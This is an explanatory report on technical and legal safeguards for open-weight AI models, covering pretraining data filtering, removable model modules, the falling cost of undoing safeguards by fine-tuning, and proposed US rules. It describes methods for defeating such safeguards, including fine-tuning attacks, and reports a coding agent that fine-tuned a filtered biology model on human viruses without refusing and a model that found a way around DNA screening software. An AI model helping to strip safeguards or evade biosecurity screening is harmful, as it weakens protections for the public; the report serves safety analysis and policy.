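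Most earlier defences try to preserve a model's refusals or its general good behaviour. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) instead examines whether a developer can stop a published model from later learning one chosen ability, even from clean data, while keeping it useful for other purposes. If the method works, it would help block any ability that the developer had left out of the original training. It would also interfere with a main reason people want open weights, which is to teach a model things its developer didn't, so the developer would have to define the forbidden ability narrowly.

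### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before a model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026, is the most thorough public test of whether this makes a model harder to misuse. EleutherAI and its partners had to search more than 400 million documents, too many to check with a large model, so they built a two-stage filter.

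1. A program looks for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers relevant to biological weapons and rare elsewhere. If a document contains fewer than two of them, it goes straight into the training data. About nine in ten documents pass.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise the unwanted material, reads the rest. It removes some documents and lets the others through.

The second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the model itself. The first needed hardly any, because it only compares words.

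The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the full collection and the others on filtered versions, topped up to the same size. Since nothing else differed, they could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

In the version that worked best, the researchers used only the word list for the first 500 billion tokens, throwing out every document it caught, more than 8% of the total. They used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The filtered model scored close to chance on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. Using the word list alone throughout left the model with slightly less knowledge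 of the dangerous topics but also slightly less general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers that experts had labelled as relevant, the same body of papers the test questions came from. The models learned something but still scored noticeably below the model trained on unfiltered data from the start. The same attack defeated *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, after a small amount of fine-tuning.

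Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models' scores did not rise. So a company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

In these experiments, EleutherAI counts a model as resistant while it scores below the unfiltered one, even if it has learned some of what was filtered out. EleutherAI also concedes that 10,000 training steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. It hopes that good training material will be hard to get.

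Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. A filtered model scored near chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

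The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the experiment shows that a filtered model can find answers in text it is given, but not that it can do expert work in a field left out of its training data. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and that they knew of no test of whether this also holds for large models. If it does, filtering would keep some of its value even against someone who can supply the model with relevant documents.

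Besides filtering, the team tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the relevant papers with errors and mixed these versions into the last part of training. EleutherAI found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology taught the models to guess better.

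### What the biology test measures

The scores come from WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 questions with four answer choices each, so guessing gives 25%. Subject experts chose topics close to biological weapons but left out anything dangerous in itself. One question is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Because this knowledge is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, researchers can be fairly open about their methods and results.

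Multiple-choice tests are easy to game. EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, barely below its unfiltered model, which was trained only until the model's score passed 50%. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. In the second, the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further.

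Even the stricter versions test only whether a model can recall relevant facts, not whether it can plan an experiment, work out why one failed or guide a beginner through laboratory work. That help may be more useful than facts to someone trying to make a weapon. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model can search the web, and a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

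The test of harmless abilities also has a gap. When the researchers checked whether the filtered models still knew ordinary biology, they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. This was sensible, but it means the reassuring general scores don't measure how much less useful a filtered model would be to a hospital virologist.

Finally, the models were small and unfinished. They handled only text, hadn't been trained to follow instructions and weren't competitive with other open models of their size. The largest open models of late 2026 have about three trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as these models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

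### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tried filtering in the same month and got a smaller effect. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained matched pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

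A filter can do well on test documents and still fail on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, and a large Claude model with written instructions did best on artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer that tested only the classifier, and not a model trained on the filtered data, would have missed this failure. At full scale, a developer may discover such a mistake only after a long training run, and may then have to start again.

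They did not establish how much of the knowledge fine-tuning would restore. The answer matters less to a company that keeps its weights private, but the result's significance for open models depends on it.

OpenAI's result was even less favourable. For gpt-oss, the company reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to answer without refusing and compared it with a similarly trained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but they found gpt-oss "not off trend" and concluded that the filtering had brought no "easy wins".

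This is better evidence against halving the material on a subject than against removing it all. A fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about 500 after such a cut, and a large model may need far fewer to learn it. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than EleutherAI's. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that attackers may gain little quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But if that is because the model has already learned most of what the text contains, this is reassuring only if what it already knows is harmless.

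The studies' results may differ because some teams filtered more thoroughly than others. EleutherAI removed about one document in twelve, including much harmless material, and produced a model that knew almost nothing about the filtered subject. But the teams used different models, data and tests, and developers seldom disclose how much they removed, so nobody can yet say how much filtering is enough.

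### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first large commercial test of filtering training data to limit hacking ability came in October 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that material about hacking had got into two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It was in the texts for *mid-training*, a later stage that uses more specialised data, and among the tasks for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general programming.

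The company then compared the model with a similar version it had trained without these measures. On its internal benchmark, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

The filtered model's score fell by only about a tenth, but its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. For an attacker who can try again, a tool that works four times in five is not much worse than one that works nine times in ten. The benchmark may also understate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered model had solved most of the tasks. If the filter mainly removed the ability to write very difficult exploits, a test made up largely of easier ones would barely show the loss.

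Moonshot's comparison also differs from EleutherAI's in that its two scores, 90.5% and 81.0%, describe the models as the company trained them. For an open release, the more important number is the filtered model's score after somebody has trained it on hacking exercises, which the comparison doesn't include. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, after which outsiders could measure that score themselves.

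If Moonshot would otherwise have published the unfiltered version, the filter left the public with a somewhat weaker hacking tool. The filtered model is still a stronger hacking tool than the Kimi K3 weights already in circulation. At least on this benchmark, the improvement in the model's general ability more than offset the effect of the filter, and this may happen again if a developer filters its next model equally hard.

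Moonshot argued in the same announcement that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Inspecting an old system requires much of the ability that the company had just reduced, so the reduction also made the model less useful for defence.

### Facts, skills and reconstruction

Filtering training data affects a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and its hacking ability differently, probably because biology depends more on facts and hacking more on skill. EleutherAI suggests that filtering works on scientific knowledge but not on tendencies such as rudeness because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, which a developer can find and leave out. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any part of the data.

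The explanation also fits hacking, although EleutherAI did not test this. A fact about a particular virus may appear in a few thousand papers that most users would never miss. Exploiting a flaw in a program takes some special knowledge, but it also takes the ability to read unfamiliar code, follow how a program uses memory, guess what will make it fail and test that guess. Programmers use the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would be left with a poor programming assistant, and programming is one of the main things people want from a model.

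The predecessor, Kimi K3, programmed well but did badly on exploits, which gives some reason to think that a model can have one skill without the other. If the distillation explanation that The Decoder suggests is right, Kimi K3 was an accidental experiment in filtering, and specialised examples make a large difference to the hardest exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro's modest loss suggests that they matter less. The two results could be consistent if specialised examples matter mostly for the hardest attacks and Moonshot's benchmark contained few of those, but that is a guess.

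More capable models may also reconstruct knowledge that a developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge that their training data never stated outright, by combining pieces scattered through it. They ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge in this way from data that a filter had correctly approved, and say that no practical theory yet predicts when they would. A good chemistry student can often derive a reaction that the textbook leaves out, and a better student can derive more. If models are similar, a filter that keeps today's model ignorant could hinder a stronger model only slightly, even with the same documents removed.

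A developer can respond by filtering out more data. Filtering has worked better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics, perhaps because the model has less left from which to infer what was removed. This is practical for virology, since most customers never ask about it, but doing the same for hacking would mean removing knowledge of software, which many customers need.

### Models with removable parts

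Ordinary filtering removes knowledge for everybody, including the hospital virologist. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to train one model with parts that its developer can take out. The work is a collaboration between the software company AE Studio and Anthropic. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds small extra blocks to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, this part of a layer turns its input h into:

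output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

Here core is the general-purpose block, E₁ to E₄ are the extra blocks, and each m is 1 when its block is in use and 0 when it isn't. Knowledge ends up in the right block because the developer controls which weights learn from which text.

- When the text is about virology, the general block and the virology block both help to predict the next word. The virology block always learns from the result. The general weights learn from it only part of the time, half in the main experiment.
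- When the text is ordinary, the general weights always learn. Now and then a randomly chosen extra block joins in, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
- After training, the developer deletes the virology block, and much of what the model learned specifically about virology goes with it.

Roland and colleagues measure what remains using a *compute ratio*. They find the point in training at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, predicted virology text as well as the stripped model does, then divide the compute used up to that point by the compute for the full training run. A ratio of 0.6 means that the stripped model matches the ordinary one 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge survives, because a model trained on no virology can still predict much of the English in a virology paper.

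The first test used two million children's stories sorted by topic. A small model had a ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines after the block for that topic was removed, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on any. GRAM averaged 0.95 and filtering 0.96 on topics the researchers chose to keep.

The second, more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as removable subjects. One training run produced five configurations that performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training. Fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method the team also tested, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. However, the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than EleutherAI's attack,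 and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the removed ability.

GRAM's advantage over filtering is clearest when the labels are incomplete. Every filter depends on recognising the dangerous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that labelling is expensive and that even a little mislabelled text could give larger models dangerous abilities, because they learn more from each example. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled text through, and 0.60 with GRAM. They think that once a block starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. However, a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, and Roland and colleagues say that such uneven errors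 need further study.

For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive blocks before publishing and keep the complete model for vetted customers. Nobody could switch the blocks back on, because they would not be in the file. A developer that wanted only one public and one private version would save one extra training run, not four, but even one run of a leading model costs a lot of money. The developer could also keep selling the ability it withheld from the public, which removes one commercial reason not to filter.

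In a simpler technique, the developer trains a model on filtered data, then teaches each sensitive subject to a small add-on and keeps the add-ons private. In the main comparison, this technique did about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when several add-ons ran together or labels were missing.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both GRAM and filtering, the stripped models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject as size increased. This is encouraging for using either method on large models, but the larger stripped models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones. Moonshot's two Kimi models show a similar pattern.

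The cybersecurity part of the experiment measured how well a model predicts research papers about cybersecurity, which is very different from breaking into a network. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether GRAM could separate hacking from programming. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where two abilities overlap heavily, a clean separation may be impossible by any method. They also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, when a commercial model learns to follow instructions and practises tasks. Some of the hacking material that Moonshot removed was in those practice tasks. GRAM has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

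## How long a technical safeguard protects

Enough fine-tuning can undo any built-in safeguard that researchers have tested so far, so how long a safeguard protects depends largely on the cost of removing it. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, compares that cost with an attacker's budget in dollars. A safeguard deters an attacker only while the cost is higher than the budget, and the cost falls every year as computing gets cheaper.

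The essay uses two rates from Epoch AI. Each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. If both apply, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. The figure for algorithms is less certain because algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

### The price of three years

Suppose a developer wants a safeguard that will keep out, for three years, anyone with less than $10,000 to spend on computing. Undoing the safeguard must still cost $10,000 at the end of the three years, so it must cost more today. At the slower rate, where this cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, it must start at about $27,000 (1.4³ ≈ 2.7). At the faster rate, a factor of 4.2, it must start at about $740,000 (4.2³ ≈ 74).

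Existing safeguards fall far short of both figures. The essay estimates that undoing the data filtering in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200. That cost would have to rise by a factor of about 140 to reach the lower figure and about 3,700 to reach the higher one. Even $200 may be too high. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts one such fine-tuning run at about $50. EleutherAI's four runs together took some 34 processor-hours, or $170 at the same prices, so the essay's estimate may cover all four. Both estimates leave out the work of finding the training material.

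A safeguard that doesn't exist yet has to meet a higher target, because the cost of undoing it falls while it is being developed. If it takes two years to develop and must then hold for three, it would have to cost $13 million to undo at today's prices, assuming that cost falls at the faster rate, by a factor of 4.2 a year (4.2⁵ ≈ 1,307).

### How cost grows with size

The $50 and $200 figures are for a model with about 7 billion weights, and the largest open models have trillions. The essay therefore asks how steeply the cost would have to rise with size, and assumes a simple formula:

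C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ

In the formula C = C₀(N/N₀)^k, C is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N weights, and C₀ is the known cost for a reference model with N₀ weights. The exponent k determines how quickly the cost rises with model size. For a model ten times as large as the reference, the cost is ten times as high if k is 1, a hundred times as high if k is 2, and only about three times as high if k is 0.5.

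If N₀ is 7 billion and N is 70 billion, N/N₀ is 10 and the cost grows by a factor of 10ᵏ. The table gives the k that would keep the cost for a 70-billion-weight model above $10,000 for three years.

| Cost to undo at 7 billion weights | k needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

If a safeguard cost $200 to undo at first, that cost would have to grow faster than the square of the model's size, even at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a tenfold larger model would have to cost almost 4,000 times as much to tamper with. If the safeguard already cost $10,000 to undo, the cost would have to grow only slightly with model size at the slower rate, but still almost as fast as the square at the faster rate. The requirement is easier to meet for bigger models, and at 700 billion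 weights every k in the table halves.

Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of text takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so k is about 1 if an attacker needs the same amount of text whatever the model's size. It is above 1 only if larger models need more text. The essay suggests that they may need less, because they learn more from each example and may piece together what a filter removed.

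### Measurements since July

The essay found no full published measurement of how tamper resistance changes with model size, but a partial one appeared in January. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched models trained on unfiltered data. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. The absolute amount of fine-tuning could still have grown with model size, because the amount of original training grew quickly.

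Maiwald, who had mentored the essay's author, published a more direct measurement in October with colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They used *protein language models*, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as a chatbot's model predicts text. They trained models of five sizes without viral proteins or their close relatives. Then they fine-tuned each model on the viral proteins and measured how much computing it needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

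| Weights | Computing needed to recover, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

The figures imply a k of about 1.2 to 1.5 from the smallest of these models to the largest, so cost grew faster than size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover with less data. The larger models learned more at each step, but filtering had also put them further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning.

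The result is promising for the method but not yet reassuring for anyone relying on it, because recovery at 3 billion weights cost less than $80. The growth may also be slowing, since k was about 1.5 to 1.9 between the first two sizes and only 0.7 to 1.2 between the last two. This is hard to tell with one training run per model and few measurements at the largest size. Recovery was harder in one case in the table. At 650 million weights, restoring performance on the viruses that the researchers classed as pathogens of concern took roughly a third of the computing.

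Applying these exponents to the $50 language model gives a rough guess. With k between 1.2 and 1.5, undoing the filter would cost $800 to $1,600 at 70 billion weights and about $70,000 to $440,000 at three trillion. The three-trillion-weight model would then meet the three-year target at the slower rate but not at the faster one. With k at 0.7, undoing its filter would cost about $3,500, and the model would miss the target at both rates. Nobody has shown that results from protein models apply to language models hundreds of times larger, and the estimate for three trillion weights varies more than a hundredfold within the range Maiwald and colleagues measured.

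Better methods could raise the starting cost instead. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, train a model on filtered data and interrupt the training with steps that push it away from the unwanted subject. To make a model with 1 billion weights catch up with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same held for EleutherAI's model, the attacker's cost would rise from $50 to $1,000, which is still a small sum.

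The initial difficulty of teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge could also be an illusion. Two models with different weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the weights of EleutherAI's unfiltered model in an equivalent form takes little compute and reproduces the apparent resistance of the filtered one. If the form of the weights can slow relearning, then slow relearning is weak evidence that missing knowledge is what holds an attacker back, and an attacker may be able to rewrite the weights too. Discarding the filtering results over this would be premature, but a developer shouldn't base a three-year promise on them.

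### Training from scratch

Nobody will pay more to undo a safeguard, however good, than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and the cost of training is falling too. The essay's example is Evo 2, an open model with 40 billion weights, trained on DNA sequences for about $10 million. If the cost of training such a model falls 4.2-fold a year, it drops below $100,000 after about 3.2 years (log 100 / log 4.2), though the essay's figure is about four. With cheaper hardware alone, it takes nearly 14 years.

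Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That would be a fall of at most about 1.8-fold a year, closer to the slower of these rates.

The ceiling may be lower than the full training cost, because an attacker can leave out data unrelated to the intended misuse. The ceiling is much higher for the largest language models. If a model cost $300 million to train, that cost would take more than five years to fall below $100,000, even at the faster rate.

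The faster rate also fits training from scratch better than tampering, because someone who trains a new model can use every improvement in design and data, while someone who fine-tunes an old one benefits only from cheaper hardware and any better fine-tuning methods. For a given published model, the true rate is therefore probably between 1.4 and 4.2. Attackers can also wait for a newer, smaller model with the same abilities, and they won't need to tamper with it if its developer left out the safeguard.

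### Skill, data and intent

Until recently, an attacker needed the skill to fine-tune a model as well as computing power, but AI agents now supply much of that skill. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the model's training data. In March 2026 Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune the model on viruses that infect humans. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for similar work, though without some training code that other researchers published later.

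The experiment did not fully restore what the filter had removed. The model became much better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk is low because other public models already do better. Still, the weekend's work shows that the difficulty of the programming gives developers little protection, although Lukosiute had engineering experience that many would-be attackers currently lack.

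Data may be a stronger barrier. AlphaFold 2 was cheap to train, but it learned from a public collection of protein structures that had cost about $12 billion and taken decades of laboratory work to produce. This barrier doesn't help where the data are already public. Black and fellow researchers had withheld the virus dataset from their earlier study, but the agent built a similar one from public sources.

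In biology, an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and the wish to kill people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. The July essay concedes that anyone who can pay for the laboratory work may not be put off by another $10,000. The extra cost would mainly stop people who have little money and would probably have failed anyway, unless AI also makes the laboratory work much cheaper. Hacking needs no laboratory, so computing is a larger share of the attacker's costs.

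The dollar figures are the cost of restoring a test score to what it would have been without the filter, not the cost of a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for their kind of model, so the dangerous ability could return before the score does, after it, or never.

### What the time is worth

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) mentions that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. If filtering protects only temporarily, that justification depends on what other people do in the meantime.

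The value of a safeguard depends on whether anyone is building defences while it holds, as well as on how long it holds. In a made-up example, some kind of misuse would cost the public $1 billion a year until defences are ready, and the defences take three years to build. If work on them starts on the day of release, a safeguard that holds for one year saves $1 billion and one that holds for three saves $3 billion, but a fourth year saves nothing more. If nobody starts until the first attack, the safeguard only postpones the same losses, however long it holds.

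To defend software, its makers have to find and repair flaws, and companies and ordinary users have to install the repairs. Three years would be plenty of time for any single repair and could be enough to clear many old flaws, though programmers would keep adding new ones. The lag between closed and open models will probably provide most of the time for this work, because built-in safeguards against hacking are still so weak.

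Screening DNA orders is a better use of the time a safeguard provides. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can check each order for dangerous sequences before they fill it. Righetti and colleagues want governments to make such checks mandatory, because an agent that can modify a model still needs somebody to make the molecule. Screening works whichever model the customer used, but companies have to keep their screening software up to date. According to *Five Things* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could reliably identify a known, though impractical, way around one commercial screening program. Governments would also have to make sure that customers can't go to a company that doesn't screen.

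Governments and research funders could also control access to new data on dangerous viruses. Righetti and colleagues favour a proposal to make researchers prove their identity and get approval before using the most sensitive datasets. The protein experiments give this some support, since a medium-sized model trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from the others. But controls can't recall data that are already public, so they become less useful with each year of delay. For powerful biological models, Righetti and colleagues would go further and give access only to verified users, which means not publishing the weights. Developers have been slow to take even simpler steps, with fewer than 2.5% of biological models having safety tests before release, although more than 100 researchers endorsed them.

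Vaccines take the longest to develop, and nobody can finish one against a virus that doesn't exist yet. If a safeguard provided three more years to prepare, that time would go into building factories, stockpiling protective equipment and planning fast trials. Companies have little reason to pay for these before there are patients, so governments would have to fund them, starting while the safeguard still seemed to be working.

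## What legal rules can ask of an open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little about other people's copies. A law on open releases therefore has to regulate mostly what the developer does before publication, or else the companies that distribute and host the copies.

One test of whether a rule leaves open release possible is whether a developer could obey it without controlling other people's copies. A requirement to publish test results passes, because a developer can do that and then publish the weights. But developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so requiring them to do so would ban open release for every developer the rule covered, even if lawmakers didn't intend a ban. Some standards are harder to classify, because a developer could meet them only with safeguards that nobody has invented.

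| What the rule demands | Can a developer comply and still publish weights? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and a safety plan | Yes | The developer shows its methods and results, not that the model is safe |
| Testing before release | Yes, if a bad result doesn't block the release | The developer or a public tester measures the risk |
| Government approval | It depends on the standard | Under a licence, the developer shows that the model is acceptable; under a power to block, the government shows that it isn't |
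| Ability to shut the model down | Yes for the developer's own servers, no for other copies | The government shows that an incident has occurred |
| Limits on import, export or hosting | Not under an export ban; otherwise yes | Often nobody, once a model falls into the forbidden category |
| A reward for tested releases | Yes | The developer that wants the reward |

None of the US federal bills discussed here had become law by 5 December 2026. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump could still veto what they pass.

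### Disclosure and safety plans

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how the largest AI developers handle catastrophic risk. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

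California's SB 53 allows developers to publish model weights. Under the law, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, so an open release needs the same public report as a closed one. Its provision on protecting weights from theft applies only to unreleased weights.

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would do something similar nationally. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their developers would have to publish a report on each model's intended uses, risk assessments and results by the day of release. Developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by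 a licensed outside organisation.

The bill gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. This makes sense for a developer that first offers a model on its own servers and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A risk assessment that assumed monitoring and account bans would be out of date once the weights were released.

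The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of marginal risk. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information doesn't count if people can find it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under that clause, a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to another chatbot that gives the same one, so the baseline wouldn't shift as other models are released. But for weapons, the bill also requires assistance "that is not publicly available", and there it doesn't rule out foundation models as a public source. A developer could argue that help from an open model already in circulation is publicly available, and a regulator or court would have to decide.

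Disclosure works only if developers disclose the right tests. The bill would require each developer to disclose the results of whatever assessments its own plan calls for. If the plan covers only the model as released, the developer could truthfully report that the model refuses dangerous requests and leave out what happens after fine-tuning. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the larger developers' plans. That official could close this gap by requiring tests of a fine-tuned version whenever a developer intends to publish the weights.

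A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident after learning enough to believe one had occurred, but the developer of an open model may never learn of it. If Congress later compared the number of reports for each, open models could look safer than closed ones simply because their developers had learned of fewer incidents.

The bill applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it could cover Moonshot or Alibaba. A fine of up to $1 million a day would be hard to collect from a company without American assets. A foreign developer that wants American business customers has more reason to comply, especially since a report costs little compared with training a model.

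The bill's details may change. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two original sponsors, published a summary of a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place. The July version would have overridden them. A week later the revised text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

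### Testing before release

The Trump administration prefers to ask developers for access to their models. A June 2026 executive order set up a programme in which companies can give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, as CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to companies but didn't publish it.

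Two news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, emphasises Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption for open models generally.

The White House has given no official explanation, so the reasons have to be inferred from what officials and reporters said around the meeting. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a framework focused on the top American products, which open models did not yet match. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished. Bloomberg also noted that Trump was due to meet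 Xi Jinping in less than two months, though it did not call this a reason.

The argument from capability is the best of these, but it supports a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would automatically exempt weaker open models and cover stronger ones once they were released. Cairncross's remark about obsolescence applies as much to closed models as to open ones.

Critics disagree about how much the exemption matters. Mark MacCarthy objects that a company shouldn't escape testing by publishing its weights. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If so, developers of open models have escaped a real obligation. The exemption matters less if companies can decline, though the government still gives up a chance to learn about open models before anyone can download them.

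Thirty days for testing would probably be manageable for an open release, since the American and British institutes had their first results on Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. But they were limited in what they could test because Moonshot hosted the model. A testing rule should therefore require the developer to give testers a copy of the weights, which they would need anyway to find out which capabilities fine-tuning can restore.

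The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make testing compulsory for developers above a computing threshold. They would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before bringing them to market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the U.S. Senate text, deployment expressly includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so developers could still publish their models, but only after taking part in the programme.

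The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's testing body. It suggests that because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This argument is less convincing for open models, because more companies publish them and other people then modify them. An agency would have to concentrate on a few of the most capable originals.

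A rule that requires safety testing needs a standard attack, because a developer that may choose its own could choose an easy one. A regulator could specify a budget, say $100,000 of computing and a month of expert work, and require the tester to report how much dangerous ability the attack restored. The results would let people compare releases, though they would not show the worst case, since some attackers have more money.

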